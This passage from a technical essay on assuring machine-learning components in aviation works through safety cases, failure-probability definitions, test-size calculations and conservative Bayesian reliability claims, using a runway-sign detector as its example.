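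Rigour can still rule out many causes of failure. Developers can document which pictures they collected, who labelled them and which version of the network they tested. They can also check the surrounding software, where an ordinary mistake may be dangerous. Khlaaf cites a case in which an invalid numerical value caused uncontrolled acceleration. She wants developers to apply the same discipline to the origin of their data. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a learned sensor includes claims that the data is sufficient, varied and validated, that it contains the relevant features, and that competent staff followed a defined training process.

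All of this is evidence about how the developers worked. A team can keep perfect records, check every label twice and still produce a detector that misses faded signs, because nobody thought to ask for pictures of them. When conventional software has no instructions for some case, a reviewer who thinks of the case can at least search the program for them. A network answers every picture, including kinds that nobody considered, and its code looks the same whether or not its training covered them. The accident record makes this more worrying, because choosing training pictures is partly a way of setting requirements, and the requirements are where aviation's process has failed.

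The contrast with conventional software is still one of degree. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that written requirements have always left out much of what matters. At a chemical plant she visited, a newly installed central control room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators had been noticing problems from smells and changes of sound as they walked through the plant, and could not do so from the control room. Similarly, the people who repaint an airport's signs may know things about faded signs that the developers of a detector never learn.

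### Models with no stated use

The problem is greatest for general-purpose models, because their developers do not specify where people will use them. Khlaaf considers the risk of systems such as GPT-3 and Claude impossible to evaluate in general because they have too many possible applications. She notes that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

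To make this possible, Khlaaf extends the operational design domain beyond physical conditions such as roads and weather to include the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise, characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors then ask what could go wrong where these categories overlap. The successors to the models she named have many more uses, which strengthens her point.

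Bloomfield and Rushby reach much the same conclusion. They observe that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know the environment the model will operate in, so the people who build applications have to do the early steps, such as analysing hazards and setting safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers should at least work through some representative applications in detail, not only the worst cases.

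Safety cases have nevertheless spread to these models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that traditional safety cases rely on known failure modes and stable designs. Developers of general-purpose models discover some capabilities only after training, and a supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose new templates that developers can keep up to date. OpenAI also issued a statement in September 2026 on safety cases for training frontier models, the most capable models.

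### Judgements as claims that others can challenge

A safety case can make engineers state their judgements where others can challenge them, though it cannot supply the missing specification. Bloomfield and colleagues build their cases from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They divide a broad claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe", into narrower ones until evidence bears directly on each. Every step has a side claim that explains why it is legitimate, for example why the narrower claims together amount to the broad one. Many expert judgements that might go unstated in an ordinary report belong in these side claims.

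The case also records "defeaters", which are reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded miss that fits nothing on the list of failure modes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that all the reviewers came from one team. Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at two workshops with defence staff and outside specialists. Their template for hazard analysis includes the following:

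| Reason for doubt | Suggested answers |
|---|---|
| It is difficult to justify that the analysis is complete | Involve a broad range of qualified people; use simulations |
| Causes are difficult to identify | Use simulations; bring in machine-learning specialists |
| The likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify | Bring in machine-learning specialists; assume the worst case; begin with limited use |
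| Simulation tools are unreliable | Review and benchmark their results; improve the tools |
| Qualified people are hard to find | Train staff; enlarge the team |

Most of these answers call for more experts, and simulation is both an answer and a source of doubt. A safety case therefore still depends on judgement, and its benefit is that a reviewer can see where that judgement is used. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence could become "horribly recursive", since an assessor who does not trust the panel that listed the defeaters will need support for the list itself.

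Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, since people who write a safety case naturally look for evidence in its favour. They want engineers to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see how engineers answered each doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask whether each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim equally well.

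A further rule is to separate what a test measured from what engineers want to conclude. Finding no new kind of failure in 5,000 pictures is a measurement, but engineers need to conclude that there is no other kind, which requires a theory of why those 5,000 pictures are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such theories largely missing for AI, where evaluators rely on methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

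### A small argument about the sign detector

Suppose the developers of the runway-sign system claim that they have identified all relevant failure modes of the sign detector. They first have to make the words precise. "Sign detector" here means the whole learned component, up to the confirmation that triggers the warning. A failure mode is "relevant" if it can occur within the operational design domain and its effect is at least minor. The developers have "identified" it if they have described both how the warning goes wrong and the conditions in which that happens. The argument could then look like this:

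| Part | Content | Support or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The engineers have identified all relevant failure modes of the sign detector | Subclaims A and B |
| Subclaim A | The list covers every way in which the warning can be wrong | A table of all combinations of scene and warning |
| Subclaim B | For each entry, the engineers know the conditions that cause it | FMEA worksheet; analysis of errors on test pictures |
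| Side claim | A and B together amount to the top claim | The agreed meanings of "relevant" and "identified" |
| Defeater 1 | The engineers who wrote the requirement also listed the conditions, so both may omit the same thing | A second group makes its own list without seeing the first |
| Defeater 2 | The test pictures come from three airports, so conditions found only elsewhere could not appear | A trial at other airports with the warning switched off |

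Subclaim A needs little judgement because the output is so simple. If the scene calls for a warning, the warning can be late, absent or intermittent. If it does not, the system can still give a steady or an intermittent warning. This list of five failures is complete, but only because it is coarse. To correct any of them, engineers need the conditions in subclaim B, which they cannot look up in a table.

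The second group should include people with different knowledge, such as a pilot and someone who maintains airport signs, to answer the first defeater. They could also use the hazard contribution modes, which would prompt them to consider a correctly recognised sign that applies only to a neighbouring road. If they add several conditions, subclaim B was premature. A failure to add any is better evidence that the list is complete if their knowledge differs from the first group's. Two groups of engineers with the same training might both forget faded signs, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

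The trial addresses the second defeater by checking for failures that are not on the list. The system runs on ordinary flights without alerting the crew, and engineers compare its confirmations with the airport's own map of signs and with what the pilots did. They need the map to find signs that both the pilots and the system overlooked. An analyst then tries to match each wrong or missing confirmation to an entry on the list. If one matches no entry, it is a rebutting defeater, and the engineers have to extend the list and re-examine how they produced it.

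Neither answer removes all doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the engineers cannot conceive of new information that would change their judgement. Anyone can conceive of an airport with an unusual sign, so the top claim does not meet that standard. The developers could narrow the claim to a list of named airports, or accept the unknown conditions as a remaining risk. They also have to decide how many flights without a surprise are enough, and any number is hard to defend without some idea of how rare the remaining surprises may be.

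### Whether an argument can meet a numerical objective

The main difficulty for this view is that safety objectives are often numerical. In the runway-sign example, the objective allows about one missed warning in a thousand flight hours. An assessor may be convinced that the developers looked carefully for causes of failure and corrected those they found, but still not know whether the detector misses one sign in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The assessor therefore has no failure rate to enter in the fault tree.

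Aviation already assigns no failure rate to conventional software and relies on the development assurance level instead. Defenders of the view can cite this as a precedent, but it applies less well to detectors. When developers of airborne software find a design error, they can normally correct it, so an assessor has some reason to think that few errors remain. Developers of a detector usually know that it misses some signs and that retraining will not remove every miss. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues thought it plausible to claim that a pedestrian tracker finds 80 per cent of the pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. Detectors have improved since, but developers still expect some errors to remain, and evidence of careful work does not show that those errors are rare enough.

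A more convincing reply is to change the system so that its safety no longer depends on the network. Engineers can add a guard, a simpler component that checks the learned one and can be assured by conventional methods. Bloomfield and colleagues describe guards that check for difficult conditions such as bad weather, for signs of trouble inside the model, and for outputs that break set limits. In the runway-sign system, a satellite receiver and a stored map could trigger the warning near every mapped sign, whatever the network outputs. Engineers could then assume that the network misses every sign, use the receiver's hardware failure rate in the fault tree, and develop the map software to the required assurance level.

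This solution requires someone to keep the map current, and if the map is good enough to meet the whole objective, the network adds little beyond finding signs that are not on it. For many tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, no comparable map exists. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a guard may not detect unstable outputs that stay within its limits, and that the guard may not perform well enough.

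In some cases, a fact about the design makes a probability unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. They consider that argument much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, if nothing connects the sign system to the brakes, no error in the network can stop the aircraft. This kind of argument cannot rule out missed signs, because nothing in the design guarantees that the network will recognise a faded one.

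Defenders may add that a wrong number is worse than no number, since people tend to trust a calculation. But an assessor who approves the system has in effect judged that missed warnings will be rarer than the objective allows. Leaving that judgement unstated conflicts with the main purpose of a safety case, which is to make judgements visible.

Leading advocates of safety cases do accept probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to support conclusions about both how reliable the system is, which may be a figure such as less than one failure in a billion hours, and how confident the assessors are in that figure. Assessors with 95 per cent confidence expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow claims about a sensor's failure rate, provided that a side claim justifies how the developers combined evidence from development with results from trials. Shaw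 thinks any assurance about the results of generative AI can only be probabilistic, because those results are statistical predictions.

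## The view that a failure probability can be defined over the expected inputs

Like those who call these failures systematic, Pai accepts that a fixed network repeats its mistakes whenever the conditions recur. But he argues that the network still has a failure probability, because its inputs are a matter of chance and nobody knows which picture the camera will send next.

### From fixed answers to a probability

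Suppose engineers could list every picture that a detector might receive, along with the probability that each is the next to arrive. They mark a picture 1 if the detector gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the pictures marked 1:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} w(x)\,p(x)$$

In this formula, x is a picture, w(x) is its mark and p(x) is the probability that it arrives. For conditions that vary continuously, such as brightness, an integral replaces the sum. As the number of pictures grows, the share that the detector gets wrong approaches the formula's value.

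The detector erred on 4 per cent of pictures at one airport and 15 per cent at another because the probabilities p(x) differed. The marks w(x) were the same at both airports.

The formula also applies to conventional software. The program that crashes on every empty flight, for example, has a failure probability of one in 500 per flight. Software engineers have long had a measure of this kind, the probability of failure on demand. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to classifiers as the "probability of misclassification per random input", and Pai treats this definition as equivalent to his own.

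Definitions of failure differ, so two published failure probabilities may not be comparable even if they describe the same network. Pai counts every incorrect answer as a failure. Dong and colleagues want to count only the errors that affect safety. For a traffic-light classifier, for example, calling a red light green is dangerous, while calling a green light red mainly affects performance. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) uses "error" for a wrong answer and "failure" for a complete loss of the component's function, which a fault in the computer can also cause.

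### Why this equals the generalisation error

The probability of failure over the expected inputs is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, which is the average loss a model would incur on new inputs. The loss is a score for how bad an answer is. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the probability of a wrong answer. For example, if a model misclassifies 4 out of 100 equally likely pictures, its average loss is 0.04, and so is its probability of a wrong answer.

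Pai states this as a theorem for yes-or-no classifiers. His proof starts with the average loss over all pairs of a picture and its correct answer. Since the loss depends only on whether the detector gets that picture wrong, he adds up the probabilities over the answers, which leaves the formula above. Developers already measure errors on test pictures, and the theorem lets them treat that measurement as an estimate of a failure probability for a fault tree.

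The proof assumes that each picture has one correct answer. That may not be true of a sign so far away that it covers only a few pixels, since the same picture could come from a scene with a sign or from one without. The equality also fails for other kinds of loss, such as those Paul and colleagues reported for their runway-alignment networks, which are not probabilities. To get a probability, engineers would have to set a limit, such as an error of two metres, and count how often the network exceeded it. Pai leaves models of this kind to future work.

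For missed signs, the relevant inputs are the pictures that contain a No Entry sign. If only 1 per cent of pictures contained a sign, a detector that never reported one would be wrong on 1 per cent of pictures but would miss every sign.

### An earlier estimate for a runway detector

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* applied the same definition in 2023 to the system that finds runways, which is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. The paper used an algorithm from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). Both papers came from Stanford University and Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

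The engineers described each picture by two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of descent, and assigned each combination a probability. A flight simulator drew the runway as it would look from that position, and the detector either found it or missed it. An algorithm chose each new position to test from areas where it predicted a failure, where successes bordered on failures, or where it had little information. It used the results to build an approximate map of the positions at which the detector fails, then weighted every point on the map by how likely an aircraft was to be there.

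Moss and colleagues ran 999 simulated pictures, and the detector failed on 571 of them because the algorithm was designed to find failures. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, so they would have expected only about six failures if they had drawn the pictures with their natural frequencies.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives the same estimate, which is 58 times the permitted value. One remedy it suggests is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. This restriction would change the inputs but not the network, and it is legitimate as long as the aircraft has another source of guidance farther out.

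Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends largely on the probabilities that engineers assign to the inputs. It is therefore odd that the two papers agree on 5.8 in 1,000, since they assume different spreads for both distance and angle, and one ran 33 rounds of the algorithm while the other ran 333. At least one of the descriptions may be inaccurate.

Another problem is that the estimate is for one picture from a random point in an approach, while the limit is for a whole approach, during which the camera takes many pictures. A detector that misses the runway in one picture may find it in the next, so engineers need to know how errors on single pictures combine before they can compare the two figures.

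Pai's runway-sign calculation includes this step, but it starts from the safety objective and derives how good the detector has to be, instead of measuring an existing detector. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, likewise connects the performance measures of a yes-or-no classifier to its failure mode so that engineers can set safety requirements on those measures.

### The runway-sign calculation

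A missed warning is rated minor, which allows about one per thousand flight hours, or 4 in 1,000 over a four-hour flight. The fault tree leaves a tenth of this, 4 in 10,000 per flight, for signs that the learned component fails to confirm. Pai halves that figure because the aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, and sets an objective of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The halving gives a limit per sign, which is the same as a limit per taxi operation if the aircraft meets one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

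Since the component needs at least 6 detections in 12 pictures, it fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one picture. Pai assumes that p is the same for all 12 pictures and that a miss in one has no bearing on the others. The probability of a particular sequence with i misses is then p multiplied by itself i times, and (1 − p) multiplied by itself 12 − i times. The number of different sequences with i misses is the binomial coefficient, "12 choose i". Adding up all the cases with 7 or more misses gives:

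$$P(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Engineers use the same formula for redundant hardware, such as a system that keeps working while at least 6 of its 12 identical parts work. In this calculation, each picture plays the role of a part. (Two of the formulas printed in Pai's paper have a wrong exponent, but his results match the correct version.)

The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, so the detector may miss the sign in at most 12.4 per cent of pictures. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. At that value, the cases with exactly 7 misses contribute 4.7 in 100,000 and those with 8 contribute 0.3 in 100,000. The remaining cases add almost nothing, so the total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

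On these assumptions, a detector that misses the sign in one picture out of ten is good enough for a component that misses one sign in 20,000. This makes the requirement much easier to test, because a test of ordinary size can measure a miss rate of 10 per cent but not a rate of one in 20,000.

Pai also derives a limit of 0.187 on the share of misses in a set of 12 pictures, which is harder to interpret. The limit is the expected number of misses (1.2) plus one standard deviation (about 1.04), divided by 12. If it applied to every set, three misses would be too many. But a detector that exactly met the requirement of 0.1 would miss three or more pictures in about 11 per cent of sets, and the component would still confirm nearly all of the signs in those sets. The limit makes more sense as a warning level than as a test for the detector to pass every time.

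### How many pictures a test needs

Developers cannot observe p directly. They measure the share of misses on a set of test pictures, and chance can make that share higher or lower than the true rate. Pai limits this discrepancy with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities that lie within fixed bounds. For n independent test pictures, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most:

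$$\delta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Solving for n gives the number of pictures needed:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Pai sets δ at one in a thousand. He takes the gap between the limit of 0.124 and the requirement of 0.1 and halves it as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2,000 (about 7.601) by twice the square of 0.012 (0.000288) gives slightly more than 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 pictures.

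Suppose the detector misses exactly 10 per cent of them. The true miss rate is then at most 0.112, unless this is one of the rare misleading tests. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 unconfirmed sign in 10,000, half the permitted number.

The choice of δ is less well founded than the rest of the derivation. Pai gives it the same order of magnitude as the safety objective. But δ is the chance that a test misleads the engineers, and the objective concerns how often a crew gets no warning, so there is no particular reason for the two to be equal.

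Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any distribution of the data. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative. It requires only about 6,800 pictures for a miss rate of 10 per cent and the same tolerance.

In practice, it may be harder to obtain independent pictures. Twelve pictures of one sign taken within about a second are nearly identical. If engineers count only one picture from each encounter with a sign, they need 26,393 encounters, or about 13,200 flights with two signs each. By comparison, the runway detector's test set in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* had 3,488 real pictures from nine flights.

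### The judgements inside the numbers

Each step of the derivation depends on a choice that needs justification. The limits in the last column of this table come from the same binomial formula, and the numbers of pictures come from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Judgement | Choice in the calculation | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a missed warning | Minor | If it were major, the objective would be 100 times stricter and the limit on p would fall from 0.124 to about 0.06 |
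| Signs per flight | Two | With four signs, the limit would fall to about 0.11 |
| Objects that resemble the sign | None in the scene | False confirmations would need a limit of their own |
| Detections needed for confirmation | 6 of 12 | With 5, the limit would be about 0.17; with 7, about 0.08 |
| Model of the misses | Independent, with constant probability | The limit of 0.124 would no longer follow from the objective |
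| Safety margin in the test | Half the gap between limit and requirement | The whole gap would need 6,599 pictures; a quarter of it would need 105,569 |
| Test data | Representative of use | The true miss rate could be above the limit despite a good test result |

The severity rating has little influence on the detector's permitted miss rate. A safety objective a hundred times stricter only halves that rate, because at least seven misses must coincide for the component to fail, which is very unlikely under the formula. The requirement is therefore much more sensitive to the assumption that misses are independent than to the judgement about how much harm a missed warning could do.

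The calculation also leaves out objects that resemble the sign, so it covers only missed signs and provides no reason to keep the confirmation threshold high. A low threshold makes missed signs rarer but false warnings more common. With a threshold of one detection, a detector that missed the sign in 49 per cent of pictures would meet the objective, but any single false detection would set off a warning. Pai plans to include false detections in later work.

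No formula can establish that the test data are representative. If faded signs are rarer in the test than in service, a larger test set with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading miss rate. Pai also acknowledges that the miss rate stays constant only while the input distribution does, so the measured rate may become inaccurate as airports change.

### Using a random model for a fixed network

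The binomial formula treats the misses as independent random events, although the detector is fixed and its pictures come from one moving camera. Dong and colleagues similarly treat successive inputs as independent. Pai admits that his 12 pictures are correlated and so do not satisfy the independence condition.

His defence is that he uses the model to set requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must still test the finished detector on realistic sequences of pictures, with all their correlations, and cannot use the binomial formula to show that it passes. This is a reasonable use of a simplified model. If the formula sets a poor target, the developers may waste time on a detector that fails the final test, but the error does not reach the aircraft as long as someone runs that test against the original objective.

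Pai also makes the stronger claim that the requirements he derived from random behaviour are the minimum, and that any systematic behaviour that meets them will also meet the safety objective. He reasons that a fixed detector leads the component to confirm every sign at best and none at worst, with random behaviour between these extremes.

The conclusion doesn't follow for the requirement on single pictures. Every failure probability lies between never and always, so placing random behaviour between them doesn't show how a particular detector behaves. The argument would need the premise that a real detector leaves no more signs unconfirmed than a random one with the same miss rate. This premise is false if, for example, one sign in ten is faded and the detector misses faded signs in all 12 pictures but finds every other sign in all 12. Its miss rate per picture is then 0.1, exactly as required,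 but the component fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted number.

A detector can also break the requirement and still be safe. Suppose it misses each sign in the first five pictures, when the aircraft is farthest away, and finds it in the remaining seven. The detector misses the sign in 42 per cent of pictures, but the component confirms every sign. A miss rate of 0.1 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the objective.

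Without any assumption about how misses cluster, the requirement must be far stricter. Each unconfirmed sign involves at least 7 misses in 12 pictures, so the share of unconfirmed signs can be as high as 12/7 of the miss rate per picture. To guarantee at most 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, the miss rate must be below about 0.00012, roughly a thousandth of Pai's limit. Real detectors probably fall between this worst case and full independence, but we need evidence about their errors to determine where.

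One requirement on Pai's list avoids the problem because it repeats the objective, that the component must leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. A component shown to meet this requirement is good enough however its misses cluster, but the conclusion then rests on the test and not on the binomial model. For that test, engineers have to run complete sequences through the whole component, with faded signs, rain and low sun as common as they will be in service, and count the signs it fails to confirm.

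Such a test loses the advantage of measuring a common event. In 10,000 independent encounters, a component exactly at the limit would fail to confirm two signs on average and have about a 14 per cent chance of confirming all 10,000. A perfect result would therefore be only moderate evidence that the component meets the objective, and at two signs per flight, the test would take 5,000 flights.

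## The view that judgement may supply a starting probability which testing must then correct

A test of the whole runway-sign component takes thousands of flights. Before it begins, engineers usually know how the team collected its pictures, what reviewers found and how similar systems have performed. Supporters of the Bayesian view want engineers to use that knowledge, provided they state it as a probability before the test and then use the rules of probability to update it with the results.

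Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the assessment. Uncertainty about the world would remain even if engineers knew that the component failed to confirm exactly one sign in 5,000, because they could not tell which sign it would be. Uncertainty about the assessment arises because engineers do not know whether the figure is one in 5,000 or one in 500. Bishop and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases because of this second uncertainty, and they want experts to express it as a probability.

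### A 10 per cent doubt about a strong claim

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, gave a short example at a workshop in June 2025. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, he supposes that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10 per cent turn out much worse, at 1 in 100. For a passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it, the probability of an accident is at most:

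$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

That is about 1 in 1,000, or ten thousand times the certified figure. Nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the manufacturer's claim is wrong. Improving the claim from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion would not reduce that chance, so the passenger's figure would hardly change.

The example is about airliners, but the same arithmetic applies to a learned component. The 10 per cent is only an illustration. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) propose studying past approvals to see how often such claims have failed, since regulators sometimes discover dangerous flaws in approved aircraft. In their version of the example, nobody knows how bad the system is if the safety argument is wrong, so they allow for the possibility that it fails every time. The upper limit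 on the probability of failure on the first flight is then about 1 in 10.

If someone states 90 per cent confidence in the argument that a new airliner is safe, and says nothing about what happens if the argument is wrong, all we can conclude is that the chance of an accident on its first flight is at most one in ten. Nobody believes the chance is that high. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini think people leave out their doubt about the argument partly because of commercial and political pressure, and partly because such doubt feels unnatural to them. People may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy about being unsure of that probability.

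### What a thousand safe missions add

If a system completes 1,000 missions without a failure, it is less likely to belong to the bad tenth, but how much less depends on how bad that tenth is. Every case in the table starts with 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is 1 in 10 million. The cases differ in the failure probability assigned to the remaining 10 per cent.

| Failure probability if the claim is wrong | Chance of 1,000 missions without failure | Doubt that remains afterwards | Probability that the next mission fails |
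|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 9.2 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 1.1 in a million |

A system that fails once in 100 missions would almost certainly have failed within 1,000, so the clean record practically rules it out. The record would probably also be clean if the system failed once in 100,000 missions, but that failure rate would add little risk. The least favourable failure rate is very close to 1 in 1,000, because it is high enough to matter and still leaves a fair chance of completing 1,000 missions without a failure.

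Two assessors could therefore report the same 90 per cent confidence, see the same 1,000 missions and reach answers that differ by a factor of more than 250, entirely because of an assumption they may not have written down.

### Taking the least favourable assumption

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking assessors only for what they can support, and then filling in the rest in the way that gives the worst result. Suppose they state a claimed failure probability c and a doubt d that the true value is higher. Bishop and colleagues proved that, after n missions without failure, the least favourable case always has the same simple form. The system fails either exactly as often as the claim allows or at one higher probability b:

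$$P(\text{next mission fails}) = \frac{(1-d)\,c\,(1-c)^n + d\,b\,(1-b)^n}{(1-d)(1-c)^n + d\,(1-b)^n}$$

The terms raised to the power n are the probabilities that a good or a bad system would have produced the failure-free record, and b takes the value that makes the result largest. In Strigini's example, the result after 1,000 missions without failure is about 4 in 100,000. It falls to 2 in 10 million, still twice the original claim, only after about 390,000 such missions.

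Before any missions, the least favourable b is 1 and the formula reduces to d + c − cd, so the result cannot be lower than the doubt, d. To treat 1 in 1,000 as an upper limit, assessors would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000.

In the early 1990s, British regulators were deciding whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware system, and the regulators accepted the new figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. By their formula,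 reasonable confidence was not enough, and people would have needed to be 99.91 per cent confident. But representative testing after the reactor was licensed did support 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

The method gives less pessimistic estimates once the component has passed some tests. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 5 in 10,000. The worst-case estimate is about 105 in 10,000 before testing, 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 demands without failure, and 5.04 in 10,000 after 1,000. It never falls below 5 in 10,000, however many demands pass without failure, because the expert has not stated any confidence in a smaller bound.

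One way to avoid this is to assign some probability to the system having no faults. If the expert is 90 per cent confident of the claim, and 50 of those 90 percentage points are belief that the system has no faults, the worst case after 1,000 demands without a failure falls from 5.4 to 1.9 in 10,000. This may be reasonable for a short, formally verified program, but it cannot be justified for a sign detector whose developers already know that it misses some signs.

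Detectors also tend to fail during testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the worst-case problem for tests that include failures and for assessors who give probabilities to several ranges of values. Assessors need the extra ranges because, if they have stated only one claim and one doubt, a single failure leaves them with no useful limit on the failure probability. The least favourable reading of "at most 1 in 10,000" is "never", which the failure disproves. All the remaining belief then moves to the doubt, and the assessors have not said how high the probability could be in that case. They would also have to say, for instance, how likely it is that the failure probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

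Salako and Muhammad point out that an assumption is conservative only for a particular question. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the airliner is a model that fails every time, its chance of surviving the first flight is 90 per cent. Its chance of surviving 100 flights is still about 90 per cent, because a model that always fails is lost on its first flight and a sound one will almost certainly complete all 100. Multiplying 0.9 by itself a hundred times would wrongly suggest that the airliner has almost no chance of surviving them.

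The formula also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes including doubt about this assumption in the assessment.

### Backup claims

Assessors can reduce the early risk by also making a more modest claim. Strigini's example is an engineer who claims a failure probability of 1 in 10 million but adds that, even if this is wrong, other facts about the system support 1 in 10,000. The second claim would be pointless if the first were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right.

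If assessors are 90 per cent confident of the main claim and certain of the backup, the backup lowers the worst case before the first mission from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 100,000. The benefit wears off after roughly 10,000 missions without failure, because by then the least favourable failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 even without the backup. For a learned component, the backup could be a guard, such as the stored map that triggers a warning near every known sign. The evidence for the guard would have to be separate from the evidence for the detector, or the same mistake could undermine both claims.

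### How many tests a claim needs

Engineers can also start from the test and ask what it shows without a prior. If a component fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. They then look for the value of p at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the component fails at most once in 1,000 trials. A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely would get almost the same result. For 99 per cent confidence in the same limit, Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 demands without a failure. They assume that the tests match real use and that someone notices every failure.

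The runway-sign component must leave no more than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. One failure raises the total to about 23,700. Even a component ten times better than required would have only a 74 per cent chance of getting through the first 15,000 encounters without a failure, so developers need a good margin over the requirement or a willingness to keep testing.

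Those numbers are large but possible for an airline with many aircraft, while the number needed for the catastrophic limit is not. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log them. According to Bishop and colleagues, some railway signalling applications apparently require one in a trillion, which would take a thousand times longer.

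The classic references for this problem are two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bishop and colleagues cite both for the conclusion that some required levels of reliability are so demanding that nobody will ever be able to claim high confidence in them convincingly. Someone who starts with every failure probability equally likely and then sees n trials without a failure should give only about a 50 per cent chance to another n trials without one. A clean record therefore supports predictions about a period of similar length, and engineers could not collect a record nearly long enough before approval to show that a catastrophic failure will occur no more than once in a billion hours.

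Faster computers and simulators can produce billions of simulated hours, but that does not automatically solve the problem, because the arithmetic then applies to the simulator. Someone still has to judge how closely its faded signs, glare and rain resemble the real ones.

### How much a prior can save

A prior can reduce the amount of testing dramatically, which is both the attraction of the Bayesian view and its main weakness. Suppose that engineers have some confidence, before testing, that the runway-sign component leaves at most 1 sign in 10,000 unconfirmed. They want the worst-case probability for the next sign to be no more than 2 in 10,000. The conservative formula gives these numbers:

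| Confidence in 1 in 10,000 before testing | Encounters needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 2,800 |
| 90% | About 390 |
| 99% | About 37 |

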